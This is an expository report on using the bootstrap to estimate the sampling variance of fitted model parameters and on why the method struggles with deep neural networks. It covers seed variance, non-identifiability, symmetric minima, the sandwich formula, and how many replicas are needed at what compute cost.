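# The bootstrap for parameter uncertainty, and why it breaks down for deep neural networks

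## What does it mean for a trained model's parameters to be uncertain?

The bootstrap is a statistical method for estimating how much a fitted model would change if someone collected its data again. The statistician Bradley Efron introduced it in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979). It builds new datasets by drawing at random from the original dataset, refits the model to each of them and measures how much the fits vary. This usually gives a sensible answer for a small model with one best fit. The bootstrap is harder to use for deep neural networks, which have millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Each refit requires a full training run, and two networks can finish with very different weights even when trained on the same data.

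### The best fit and its sampling variance

Learning from data starts with a source that nobody can inspect directly. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, describes it in two parts: a generator produces inputs x from a fixed but unknown distribution, and a "supervisor" returns an output y for each input, again according to an unknown distribution. The learner has a family of functions f(x; w), one for every setting of the parameters w, and a training set D of n independent pairs (x, y). A loss function ℓ scores how badly a prediction misses the true output. Ideally the learner would pick the w with the lowest expected loss over the whole source. Since the source is unknown, the learner minimises the average loss on the training data instead:

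L(w; D) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The parameter vector that makes this average smallest is the empirical risk minimiser, ŵ(D) = argmin L(w; D). Least squares and maximum likelihood are special cases. Vapnik wanted to know how well ŵ(D) would predict new cases, whereas parameter uncertainty concerns how much ŵ(D) changes when D changes.

The trained parameter ŵ = argmin L(w; D) varies because the dataset D is a random draw. Its sampling variance is its variance over all the datasets of size n that the source could have produced. *Twin-Boot* (Brito, 2025) defines true parameter uncertainty as this variance. For a model with many parameters, it becomes a covariance matrix with each parameter's variance on the diagonal.

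For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts w for every case. If the loss is the squared error, then L(w; D) = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w)², and its slope is zero only where w equals the average of the yᵢ. If single observations have variance σ², the average of n independent ones has variance σ²/n. One of Brito's test cases is a cloud of 400 points in the plane with variance 120 in each direction. Each coordinate of the fitted centre therefore has a sampling variance of 120/400 = 0.3, or a standard deviation of about 0.55. A hundred times as much data would cut the standard deviation to a tenth.

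This calculation used σ², a property of the source that the analyst of a real dataset does not know. Nor can the analyst watch ŵ(D) vary, because there is only one D. An analyst who obtained a second dataset would normally pool it with the first and fit the model once. For the average, the scatter of the observations can stand in for σ², so the same sample gives both the estimate and an estimate of its accuracy. Efron and Gong (1983) use this as their starting point. But the formula does not carry over in any obvious way to other estimators, even one as simple as the median. *Bootstrap Methods* addresses the general problem of estimating a sampling distribution from a single sample of an unknown distribution.

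### What the seed adds

In a linear model fitted by least squares, the estimated parameters are ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the inputs, y contains the outputs and no column of X is a linear combination of the others. Fitting the model twice to the same data therefore gives the same parameters. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) point out in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* that when the fit is deterministic, as it is here, the parameters vary only because the data are random.

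Networks have no such formula. Training begins from random weights, computes the gradient of the loss (the vector of its first derivatives) on a small batch of data, moves the weights a short step downhill, and repeats this many thousands of times. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) say in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* that finding the exact empirical risk minimiser is not feasible in deep learning, for two reasons. The loss is non-convex, so it can have many separate minima, and the parameters are not identifiable, meaning that different parameter values can give the same function. Practitioners instead get the network at which a particular training run stopped.

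The seed, named after the number that starts a computer's random number generator, covers the random choices of that run other than the dataset. In *PolyPythias* (2025), which trained Pythia language models of five sizes with ten seeds each, the seed sets the starting weights and the order in which the data arrive. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varies the two separately, for a language model of 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens (word fragments). Across five runs each, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two contributions were independent and additive, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but either source alone seems to produce most of the spread.

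It also does not help much to ask whether a seed did well because of its starting weights or its data order. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) crosses the starting weights and data orders of ten seeds, which makes ninety new combinations, and trains each one in full. A seed's original score after further training on a task predicted neither how its starting weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) nor how its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). There was only one run per combination, so this is only evidence of an interaction, but it is a good reason to treat the seed as a single variable, s.

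The trained weights are a function w(D, s) of the data D and the seed s. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) write the fit as determined when both are fixed, but still random when only the data is fixed. They treat the seed as independent of the data. Huang and colleagues are more careful and let the distribution of the training randomness depend on D.

Once there are two sources of variation, the variance of any single weight splits into two terms by the law of total variance:

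Var(w) = E_D[ Var_s(w | D) ] + Var_D( E_s[w | D] )

The first term is the weight's variance across seeds on a fixed dataset, averaged over datasets. The second is the variance, across datasets, of the weight's average over seeds. For the linear model, the first term is zero and the second is the sampling variance. For a network, both terms can be nonzero.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, apply the same identity to predictions and argue that only simulation can separate the two terms, because separating them requires repeated draws of both datasets and seeds. They drew 20 datasets from a one-input artificial data source used in earlier work by other researchers, and trained 10 networks on each. For real data, they instead divide the dataset into disjoint pieces, which is an approximation because each piece is smaller than the full dataset.

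### Landscapes, basins and curvature

The two sources of variation are easier to picture on the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of the parameters. With two parameters, the landscape is a surface over a plane, and training moves downhill on it. A network's landscape has one horizontal direction for each parameter.

A basin is a region around a minimum where the loss stays low. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) distinguishes wide basins, where the loss rises slowly in most directions, from deep ones, whose minimum lies well below the surroundings. The boundary of a basin is a matter of convention. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model as having a "σ-basin" if adding random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its weights lowers its average score on a benchmark by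 no more than a small tolerance. This definition applies the same idea but uses benchmark performance instead of the training loss.

Sluijterman and colleagues use this picture to separate the effects of data and seed. Runs with different starting weights and data orders explore different parts of the same landscape and can settle in different minima. Different data change the landscape itself, so each minimum shifts a little. Local uncertainty is the size of that shift, measured as the sampling variance of the minimum within one basin. Inter-basin distance is how far apart the minima of different basins are.

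How far a minimum shifts depends on the curvature around it. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and near a minimum ŵ the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

Suppose a fresh dataset changes the loss slightly, giving it a small slope g at the old minimum ŵ. The new minimum is then at about ŵ − H⁻¹g. The same slope moves the minimum very little in a sharply curved direction and much further in a nearly flat one. In the one-parameter example, the second derivative is 2 and the slope at the old minimum is −2 times the change in the average, so the fitted value moves by exactly the change in the average. If some direction is completely flat, H has no inverse, and the data do not determine the position of the minimum along that direction.

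*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a model with N parameters has an N × N Hessian, H, which is too big to compute or store explicitly for large networks. For the largest model in *PolyPythias*, with 410 million parameters, H has about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ entries. Researchers instead use summaries such as the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction. They can estimate it from products of H with a vector, using compute proportional to N.

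### Parameters, predictions and noise

Uncertainty about a parameter differs from uncertainty about an outcome. With Brito's 400 points, the fitted centre has a standard deviation of about 0.55 in each coordinate, while the next observation scatters around the true centre with a standard deviation of about 11, the square root of 120. More data would shrink the first number but not the second. The machine-learning literature usually calls noise in the outcome aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Researchers disagree about whether this distinction is meaningful. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) cites both sides and argues that measures of either kind follow from the choice of model and loss.

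Intervals come in two kinds for the same reason. Sluijterman and colleagues say that a confidence interval should cover the true value of the function at some input, and a prediction interval should cover a new observation there, including its noise. A 95% interval should contain its target in 95% of repetitions of the entire experiment, which consists of drawing the data, training the network, and computing the interval. Because training is one of the steps, each repetition uses a new seed. Sluijterman and colleagues hold the inputs fixed across repetitions and let only the outputs vary, whereas Brito's definition redraws input-output pairs, and the two conventions can give different variances.

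The prediction, f(x; w), lies between the parameters and the outcome. If the weights vary only a little around one minimum, with covariance matrix Σ, the variance of the prediction is approximately ∇f(x)ᵀ Σ ∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the vector of derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights. Large variances in the weights can therefore coexist with small variances in the predictions, and looking only at the weights can overstate the uncertainty about the function. For example, in the model f(x) = w₁w₂x, the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give the function 6x, so data can determine the slope to any precision without determining either weight. At (2, 3) the derivatives are (3x, 2x), so a small step in the direction (2, −3) leaves the prediction unchanged to first order.

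A small variance also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations*, Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024) split the expected squared error of a prediction in the standard way, into squared bias, variance over datasets, and noise. A method that makes the same mistake on every dataset has bias but little variance. Jiménez and colleagues found an example among networks trained with regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. The networks smoothed over a rapidly changing stretch of the true function in much the same way, so they disagreed little there.

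### Who needs parameter uncertainty

The parameters that researchers want error bars on often have a physical interpretation, even in a model that contains a neural network. Schmid and colleagues work with universal differential equations, which combine known equations for a system, such as the spread of an infection, with a neural network that fills in the unknown terms. They fit the two parts jointly. An interval for a parameter of the known equations helps researchers judge how far to trust the mechanism they have proposed. The network's weights, which have no physical interpretation, matter only through their effect on those parameters and on the predictions.

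People who solve inverse problems, which reconstruct a cause from its measured effects, also need parameter uncertainty. In seismic full waveform inversion, the parameters are the speeds of sound waves at points underground, typically more than 10,000 of them, and a map of their standard deviations shows which parts of the image are reliable. *Linearised versus Nonlinear Estimates of Uncertainty in Full Waveform Inversion* (Zhao and Curtis, 2026) compares two ways of estimating this uncertainty. One uses the curvature at the single best fit, and the other fits a distribution over the full parameter space. Both recovered the average image accurately, but they disagreed about the uncertainty, especially near the boundaries between layers, and the curvature-based method gave biased estimates of the volumes of geological bodies. Both methods estimate Bayesian uncertainty, a probability distribution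 over parameters given the data and prior knowledge, rather than sampling variance. The comparison is still relevant to trained models, because an estimate made at one minimum can miss many of the parameter values that the data allow.

Brito produces a map of this kind for a simplified seismic problem with 900 unknowns. Brito also uses parameter uncertainty during training, to set how much random noise is added to the weights for regularisation. Nobody interprets the individual weights of an image classifier trained this way, but the noise should still reflect how loosely the data constrain them.

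All of these users want to know how precisely the data determine the parameters. For a linear model, refitting on resampled data can answer this, because only the data can make the refits differ. Refitting a network on resampled data with a new seed each time produces weight vectors w(D₁, s₁), w(D₂, s₂) and so on. These can differ because a minimum has shifted within its basin, because the fits ended in different basins, or because the weights changed in ways that leave the function the same. Brito calls the divergence between independently trained models "a meaningless measure of uncertainty". Testing this strong claim requires working out what the spread of refitted networks does measure.

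## How does the bootstrap estimate that uncertainty, and when is it right?

An analyst who knew the source of the data could find the sampling variance of ŵ(D) by drawing many datasets of size n from it, fitting the model to each one and taking the variance of the fits. The bootstrap runs this simulation with the observed data in place of the source.

### Efron's procedure

For a fitted model, the method in *Bootstrap Methods* comes down to four steps:

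1. Treat the n observations as if they were the whole source, each with probability 1/n.
2. Draw n observations from them at random with replacement, so that some can come up more than once and others not at all.
3. Refit the model to this resample. The result is a bootstrap replica, ŵ*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and take the variance of the B replicas.

For a single parameter, the last step computes (1/(B − 1)) Σ_b (ŵ*_b − w̄*)², where w̄* is the average of the replicas. With many parameters, the same calculation gives a covariance matrix.

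The bootstrap uses what statisticians call the plug-in idea. The sampling variance is some function V(F) of the source distribution F. The analyst does not know F, but can compute V(F̂), where F̂ is the distribution that puts probability 1/n on each observation. Efron's justification is fairly modest. The answer would be exactly right if F equaled F̂, and F̂ is a central member of the set of distributions that could plausibly have produced the data. When F differs from F̂, the accuracy of the answer depends on the quantity in question, and Efron mostly uses examples to assess it.

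The bootstrap estimate has two errors. One comes from using F̂ instead of F, and only more data can reduce it. The other comes from stopping after B replicas instead of computing V(F̂) exactly. More refits reduce this second error, so the choice of B depends on how much compute each refit takes.

The replicas scatter around ŵ, not w₀, the parameter vector that minimises the expected loss over the source. The bootstrap assumes that ŵ* differs from ŵ in roughly the way that ŵ differs from w₀. The scatter therefore estimates the typical size of the error in ŵ, but not the direction of the error for this particular dataset.

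### An example with five numbers

If the data are 2, 4, 4, 6, 9 and a one-parameter model predicts w for every case, the fit is the average, 5. One possible resample is 4, 4, 4, 9, 9, which gives a replica of 6, and another is 2, 2, 4, 6, 6, which gives 4. We can calculate the variance of the replicas without going through all 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely sequences of draws. The squared distances of the five numbers from 5 are 9, 1, 1, 1 and 16, which sum to 28. A single draw therefore has variance 28/5 = 5.6, and the average of five independent draws has variance 5.6/5 = 28/25 = 1.12. This is the exact bootstrap variance, which simulation would approach as B grows.

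The usual textbook estimate is a little larger. It divides 28 by n − 1 = 4 to estimate the variance of one observation, which gives 7, and then divides by 5 to get 1.4. The bootstrap estimate is 4/5 of that, or (n − 1)/n in general. Squared distances have a smaller sum when measured from the sample's own average than from the true mean, so on average F̂ has a smaller variance than F by exactly this factor. The textbook estimate corrects for this. With Brito's 400 points the factor is 0.9975 and hardly matters. In a linear regression with p parameters and constant noise variance, however, the squared residuals average only (n − p)/n times the noise variance. This shortfall becomes serious when p is a sizeable fraction of n.

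The same procedure works for estimators without a simple variance formula, such as the median. The median of the five numbers is 4. A resample's median is at or below a given value when at least three of its five draws are, so binomial probabilities give the distribution of the replicas. A replica is 2 with probability 0.058, 4 with probability 0.625, 6 with probability 0.260 and 9 with probability 0.058. The variance of the replicas is about 2.24, twice that of the average.

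Efron used the same calculation in *Bootstrap Methods* to show that the bootstrap variance of a median is correct in large samples. The jackknife, an older method that leaves out one observation at a time, fails here. Leaving out one observation can only move the median to a neighbouring position, so the estimate depends on the widths of one or two gaps in the data. It stays random however large the sample is, and on average it is twice the correct value. Efron also simulated samples of 13 observations from a normal distribution, for which the expected size of the median's error, on a suitable scale, was 0.95. The bootstrap estimates averaged 1.01 over 200 simulated datasets, but their standard deviation was 0.31, about a third of the correct value.

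Another of Efron's tests refits a classifier, which is closer to this report's problem. Linear discriminant analysis separates two groups of points with a straight boundary, and its error rate on the points used to fit it is usually lower than its true error rate. With ten points in each group, the gap between the two rates had a standard deviation of 0.143 across 1,000 simulated datasets. Bootstrap estimates of that standard deviation, using 100 replicas each, averaged 0.131. With twenty points in each group, the standard deviation was 0.103 and the bootstrap estimates averaged 0.097, which was still too low, but by less.

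The replicas can also supply a confidence interval. One option is the range that contains, for example, the central 90% of the replicas. Paass uses this option for networks in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*. A second option is to treat ŵ* − ŵ as a stand-in for ŵ − w₀, which gives the mirror image of the first range about ŵ. The two ranges agree if the replicas are symmetric around ŵ. For the median, Efron found that the second option reversed the standard interval, and he attributed this to the inference from replicas to interval, not to the resampling.

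### Resampling as reweighting

A resample leaves out a good part of the data. Each draw has a 1 − 1/n chance of missing a given observation, so the chance that all n draws miss it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e ≈ 0.368 as n grows. For large n, a resample therefore contains about 63.2% of the distinct observations on average. About 18% of the observations appear exactly twice and 8% appear three times or more. For a sample of five, the average share of distinct observations is 67.2%. Paass suggests measuring a replica's prediction error on the observations left out of its resample.

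It is convenient to describe a resample by how many times each observation appears in it. If vᵢ is the count for observation i, the replica minimises a reweighted loss:

L*(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The counts follow a multinomial distribution. Each has mean 1 and variance 1 − 1/n, and any two have covariance −1/n because the total is always n.

Once the counts are treated as weights, they don't need to be whole numbers. The Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1981, draws them from a Dirichlet distribution. It places n − 1 points at random on the interval from 0 to 1 and multiplies the lengths of the n gaps by n. These weights also have mean 1, with variance (n − 1)/(n + 1), and every observation keeps some weight. For the five numbers, the variance of the mean is 28/30 ≈ 0.93, compared with 1.12 from the ordinary bootstrap, but the two versions agree closely once n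 is more than a few dozen. In the Bayesian version, the spread represents a Bayesian's uncertainty about the parameter given the data.

In regression, the four steps above resample whole input-output pairs, which matches Brito's definition of sampling variance. The residual bootstrap instead keeps the inputs and redraws only the noise, which matches the convention of Sluijterman and colleagues. *Bootstrap Methods* describes this version for nonlinear regression. The analyst fits the model, computes the residuals (the differences between the outputs and the predictions), draws n of them with replacement, adds them to the predictions to make new outputs, and refits. This assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every input. Efron thought this assumption was usually worth making, because methods that treat each row of data as a unit are more general, and their generality makes their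 estimates less precise.

Paass describes the "wild" bootstrap, which the statisticians Wu and Liu proposed in the 1980s, for noise that varies with the input. It leaves each residual at its own input and multiplies it by a random factor with mean 0 and variance 1. Both versions have a problem when a network fits its training data exactly, as many modern networks can, because every residual is then zero and the new outputs are the same as the old ones.

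The parametric bootstrap replaces F̂ with a fitted distribution of an assumed form. For the five numbers, an analyst might assume a normal distribution, estimate its mean as 5 and its variance as 5.6, and draw new samples of five from it. The average again has variance 5.6/5 = 1.12, but the median has a different bootstrap distribution because normal draws can fall between the observed values. The parametric bootstrap uses the data more efficiently when the assumed form is right, but adding replicas does not correct the error from a wrong form.

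A related method, subsampling, draws b observations without replacement, where b is smaller than n. It works under weaker conditions than the bootstrap, provided that b grows with n while b/n shrinks to zero. The fits vary more because they use less data, so the analyst has to multiply their variance by b/n. *Model Selection for Neural Network Models* (La Rocca and Perna, 2015) uses subsampling to test which inputs a small network needs.

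### How far a replica moves

The bootstrap variance of the average was easy to calculate exactly. For other models, a short derivation gives an approximate variance, and each step needs an assumption.

Write gᵢ for the gradient of observation i's loss at the original fit ŵ. At a minimum the slope of the training loss is zero, so

(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ = 0

This assumes that ŵ lies in the interior of the allowed parameter region, since the loss could still slope downwards at the edge. It also assumes that training reached the minimum, because the slope is not yet zero if training stops early.

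The replica ŵ* is a minimum of the reweighted loss, so the reweighted slope is zero there. Expanding that slope around ŵ gives

0 ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ gᵢ + H*(ŵ* − ŵ)

where H* is the Hessian of the reweighted loss at ŵ. The expansion is only accurate if ŵ* is close to ŵ. The optimiser therefore has to find the same minimum each time, shifted a little by the new weights. Nothing in the equation guarantees this, because the slope is zero at every other minimum too.

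The next step replaces H* with the original Hessian H. Both are averages over the same observations, but H* uses the resampled weights. The two are close when there are many data points per parameter, but when there are few, the replacement can fail badly. In a linear model with 70 parameters and 100 data points, H normally has an inverse, but a typical resample contains only about 63 distinct points. These can't determine 70 parameters, so H* has no inverse and the refit has no unique solution.

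Finally, solving for the displacement gives

ŵ* − ŵ ≈ −H⁻¹ (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ gᵢ

This requires H to be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The result is the earlier formula for the shift of a minimum, except that the slope now comes from the weights.

The only random quantities on the right are the weights. Their variances and covariances are known, and the covariance terms cancel because the gᵢ add up to zero. Writing S = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ for the average outer product of the gradients, the covariance of the replicas is approximately

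Cov(ŵ*) ≈ H⁻¹ S H⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because S sits between two copies of H⁻¹. S measures how much the gradient varies across observations, and H measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. For the five numbers, each gradient is −2(yᵢ − 5), so S = 4 × 5.6 = 22.4, and H = 2. The formula gives 22.4/(2 × 2 × 5) = 1.12. It is exact here because the loss is quadratic and every observation contributes the same curvature.

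The bootstrap is right when the real sampling variance has the same form as the bootstrap variance. Repeating the expansion around w₀ for a fresh dataset shows that ŵ − w₀ is approximately −H₀⁻¹ times the average gradient at w₀, where H₀ is the Hessian of the expected loss. If the observations are independent and their gradients have finite variance, the covariance of ŵ is approximately H₀⁻¹S₀H₀⁻¹/n, where S₀ is the expected outer product of the gradients. As n grows with the number of parameters fixed, H approaches H₀ and S approaches S₀, so the two variances agree. This also requires w₀ to be unique, because if several parameter vectors minimise the expected loss, ŵ can be near one of them for one dataset and near another for the next.

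The argument does not require the model to be correct. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, S₀ equals H₀ and the sandwich formula shortens to H₀⁻¹/n. *Bootstrap Methods* notes that the parametric bootstrap reproduces this shorter formula, which is Fisher's classical bound. If the model is wrong, the shorter formula generally gives the wrong variance, while the sandwich formula still gives the sampling variance of the best available fit. The sandwich formula also requires no refitting, so it might replace the replicas altogether.

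The variance of the replicas depends on whether every refit finds the same minimum. Suppose the model in the example predicts w² instead of w. The loss now has two minima, at √5 ≈ 2.24 and at −√5, and both predict 5. If every refit starts from a positive value and moves downhill in small steps, it ends near 2.24, and the sandwich formula gives a variance of 0.056. If the starting sign is random, half of the refits end near −2.24, and the variance of the replicas is 5, about ninety times as large. The prediction w² has variance 1.12 either way. Only the 0.056 measures how far a minimum moves when the data change, and an analyst could recover it by requiring w to be positive.

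### From the derivation to theorems

The errors in each step of a heuristic expansion could add up, so the expansion doesn't prove that the bootstrap works. In *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap* (1981), Peter Bickel and David Freedman proved that it works in large samples for the average, for quantiles such as the median and for several other statistics. For the average, their proof assumes only that the variance is finite. If the variance is infinite, as it is for some very heavy-tailed distributions, the replicas of the average have the wrong distribution no matter how much data there is.

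Paass gives two general conditions for the bootstrap to be right. The estimator must be consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as the data grow, and the distribution of the replicas must depend smoothly on the source distribution. The second condition fails when the source is uniform between 0 and an unknown upper limit, and the largest observation is used to estimate that limit. That observation appears in a resample with probability about 63.2%, so most replicas equal the original estimate. But the original estimate almost never equals the true limit. However much data there is, the distribution of the replicas around the estimate does not match the distribution of the estimate around the true limit.

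A standard theorem covers M-estimators, which are estimators that minimise an average loss. It makes roughly the same assumptions as the derivation: a unique minimiser w₀ in the interior of the parameter region, a nonsingular Hessian there, gradients with finite variance that change smoothly with w, and refits that converge to the same w₀. Under these assumptions, √n(ŵ* − ŵ), given the data, has the same limiting normal distribution as √n(ŵ − w₀). This does not guarantee that the variance of the replicas is right, because a few replicas far from the rest can dominate the variance while leaving most of the distribution unchanged.

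For linear regression, Paass cites Freedman's 1981 proof that resampling pairs is consistent, even when the amount of noise varies with the input. Later work by Bickel and Freedman allowed the number of parameters to change with the sample size n. But resampling pairs does not work for kernel regression, which predicts by averaging nearby observations. When Paass wrote, the theory for neural networks still needed more investigation.

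### The theorems for small networks

White (1989) argued in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* that procedures for training networks are inherently statistical techniques, so existing statistical theory applies to them. La Rocca and Perna restate the resulting theorem for a network with one hidden layer, which adds up the outputs of several units, each a smooth S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the inputs. The theorem assumes that the weights lie in a bounded region and that the expected loss has a unique minimum w₀ in its interior. Under general regularity conditions, the trained weights then converge to w₀. If H₀ and S₀ are also nonsingular, √n(ŵ − w₀) approaches a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance. A network must therefore meet the same conditions as any other M-estimator before the usual analysis applies.

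Franke and Neumann (2000) then established in *Bootstrapping Neural Networks* that bootstrap estimates of the distribution of a network's parameters are consistent. Franke summarises the theory behind this result in *Portfolio Management and Market Risk Quantification Using Neural Networks*. He splits the matrix S₀ into a part that comes from noise in the outputs and a part that comes from misfit, the gap between the true function and the network's best approximation of it. The second part is zero if the network can represent the true function exactly. The bootstrap he describes resamples residuals, so it requires the noise to be independent and identically distributed.

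Franke tested the method on simulated time series of 200 values, in which each value depended on the one before through a bump-shaped function. The network had three hidden units and ten weights. He compared the fits from 500 resamples of a single series with the fits from 500 newly simulated series. The 90% confidence bands for the function "agree remarkably well", and so did the distributions of the error at four chosen inputs. This is good evidence for the bootstrap at this scale, with twenty observations per weight. However, he compared fitted functions, so the test did not directly check the distribution of the weights, which the theorem concerns.

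#### Symmetric copies

These networks, as they stand, do not meet the uniqueness condition. Medeiros and Teräsvirta (2001), in *Statistical Methods for Modelling Neural Networks*, give three reasons. First, swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a network with h units has h! equivalent orderings. Second, the S-shaped activation function is symmetric, which gives each unit two equivalent sets of weights. With Franke's activation function, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit turns one set into the other. His three-unit network therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 copies of any ordinary minimum. Third, the network may contain an unnecessary unit. If that unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value.

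Medeiros and Teräsvirta deal with the first two problems by restricting the parameters. They order the units, for example by output weight, and require one input weight of each unit to be positive. La Rocca and Perna cite a similar ordering rule. Such rules keep one of the 48 copies and do not change what the network can represent. An analyst can also apply them after training, by sorting each replica's units and reversing signs where necessary. The rules work well as long as the units are clearly different. When two units have almost the same output weight, a small change in the data can swap their order, and the replica's parameters will then seem to have changed a lot when they have hardly changed. In the theorem's terms, the minimum is too close to the edge of the allowed region.

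Franke defines w₀ as "the parameter" that gives the network's best approximation to the true function, which assumes that the set of parameters he allows contains only one such parameter. The 48 copies are harmless under that assumption, but the proof does not show that separately trained networks will end at the same copy.

An unneeded hidden unit is a different problem because its minima form a continuous set, where the Hessian is singular and no ordering rule can pick out one minimum. Medeiros and Teräsvirta therefore start with a small network and add a hidden unit only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the existing ones are enough. Deep learning practitioners usually do the opposite and choose a network much larger than the data require. Without these precautions, Medeiros and Teräsvirta say, the estimates can't be expected to converge to their true values and have no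 asymptotic distribution, which leaves a bootstrap of the parameters with nothing to estimate.

#### Local minima

Another difficulty is that the theorems concern the parameters with the lowest training loss, but the optimiser may stop at a minimum with a higher loss. La Rocca and Perna are not very concerned about this. They cite White for the view that multiple minima have no essential effect in large samples, and they point to global search methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a step that increases the loss so that it can escape a poor minimum.

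Franke ran into the problem in a second simulation, where the noise varied with the input and the series had 500 values. The optimiser tended to end in local minima whose functions fitted badly. He solved this by starting it from many random values, and suggested simulated annealing as an alternative. That is reasonable for a network with ten weights, but a bootstrap has to repeat the search for every replica, since a replica that stops at a poor minimum adds variance unrelated to the data. Restarts also help less when many minima are about equally good, because the lowest one may be in a different region of parameter space after each resample, even if the search is perfect.

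#### Giving up the unique minimum

Training can fail to recover the true weights of even a very small network. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (2019) includes a simulation in which the true function is a network with two hidden units. After 30,000 training iterations, the fitted weights did not match the true ones, which the paper attributes to the loss of identifiability. It concludes that theory should study the estimated function rather than the weights, and proves results about that function.

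A more recent approach keeps the parameters but does not require a single correct value. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) defines consistency for a class of neural classifiers as convergence to the set of all parameter vectors that minimise the expected loss, meaning that the distance between the fits and that set goes to zero. This is a useful guarantee about how well the classifiers eventually perform, but it does not give a sampling variance for the weights. The fits can approach the set without settling near any one point in it, so the sandwich formula has no single point to expand around.

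## How many replicas are needed, and what do they cost?

The theorems concern the exact bootstrap variance, but an analyst with B refits has only a noisy estimate of it. When each refit is a full training run, it matters how small B can be.

### The error from a small B

Suppose the replicas of one weight follow a normal distribution with variance τ². The analyst estimates τ² with the replicas' sample variance, s². Then (B − 1)s²/τ² has a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is B − 1 and whose variance is 2(B − 1). So s² is right on average, and

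Var(s²) = τ⁴ × 2(B − 1)/(B − 1)² = 2τ⁴/(B − 1)

Brito gives the same formula. The standard deviation of s², as a fraction of τ², is √(2/(B − 1)). Taking a square root roughly halves a small relative error, so the relative error of the standard error s is about

1/√(2(B − 1))

The relative error in the estimated standard error is 24% with 10 replicas, 10% with 50, 5% with 200 and 2% with 1,000. Halving the error takes about four times as many replicas. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula for this error, so estimating the standard error of one weight in a huge network takes no more replicas than estimating the standard error of a straight line's slope.

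Replicas with heavier tails than the normal distribution need a larger B. In general, Var(s²) = τ⁴(2/(B − 1) + κ/B), where κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a normal distribution. An exponential distribution has κ = 6, so with 50 replicas the estimated standard error has a relative error of about 20%, compared with 10% for a normal distribution.

There is little point in making the error from using a finite number of replicas much smaller than the error from the data. In Efron's simulations with 13 observations, the bootstrap estimates for the median varied between datasets by about a third of the correct value. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so with a relative error of 33% from the data, the total is about 41% for 10 replicas, 35% for 50 and 33% for 1,000. Increasing the number from 50 to 1,000 barely reduces the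 error. More replicas are worthwhile with a larger dataset, because the error from the data is smaller.

### Why interval endpoints need more

The ends of a percentile interval depend on the tails of the replicas' distribution, where there are few replicas. The upper end of a 95% interval is the 97.5th percentile. On average, only 1.25 of 50 replicas lie above it, and with 10 replicas, usually none do.

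If the replicas are normal and B is large, the percentile method's estimate of the 97.5% point has a standard deviation of about 2.67τ/√B. Multiplying s by 1.96 instead gives an endpoint with a standard deviation of about 1.39τ/√B. The percentile method therefore needs about 3.7 times as many replicas for the same precision, or roughly 740 instead of 200, but it does not assume that the replicas are normal.

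*A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (Lam, 2022) compared the percentile and standard-error methods on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 observations from an exponential distribution. Each method produced nominal 95% intervals for the value below which 60% of the distribution lies. With 10 replicas, the percentile intervals contained the true value 80% of the time, and the standard-error intervals 88%. With 50 replicas, the figures were 92% and 93%.

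Lam also cites a 1986 result by Peter Hall, who showed that certain one-sided intervals keep good coverage with few replicas if the nominal coverage is a multiple of 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of replicas. For 95% coverage, or 19/20, Hall's rule suggests at least 19 replicas.

### Compute and memory

Jain and Bates trained a ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each run took about 30 minutes on a machine with two V100 graphics processors. Developers of frontier language models rarely publish the cost of a training run, so the last column of this table assumes $100 million per run for illustration. The total cost is proportional to the true cost per run.

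| Replicas | Relative error of a standard error | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Language model at $100 million a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 5 hours | $1 billion |
| 50 | 10% | 25 hours | $5 billion |
| 200 | 5% | 100 hours | $20 billion |
| 1,000 | 2% | 500 hours | $100 billion |

A patient researcher can bootstrap the image network. For the language model, even a single replica doubles the cost of training.

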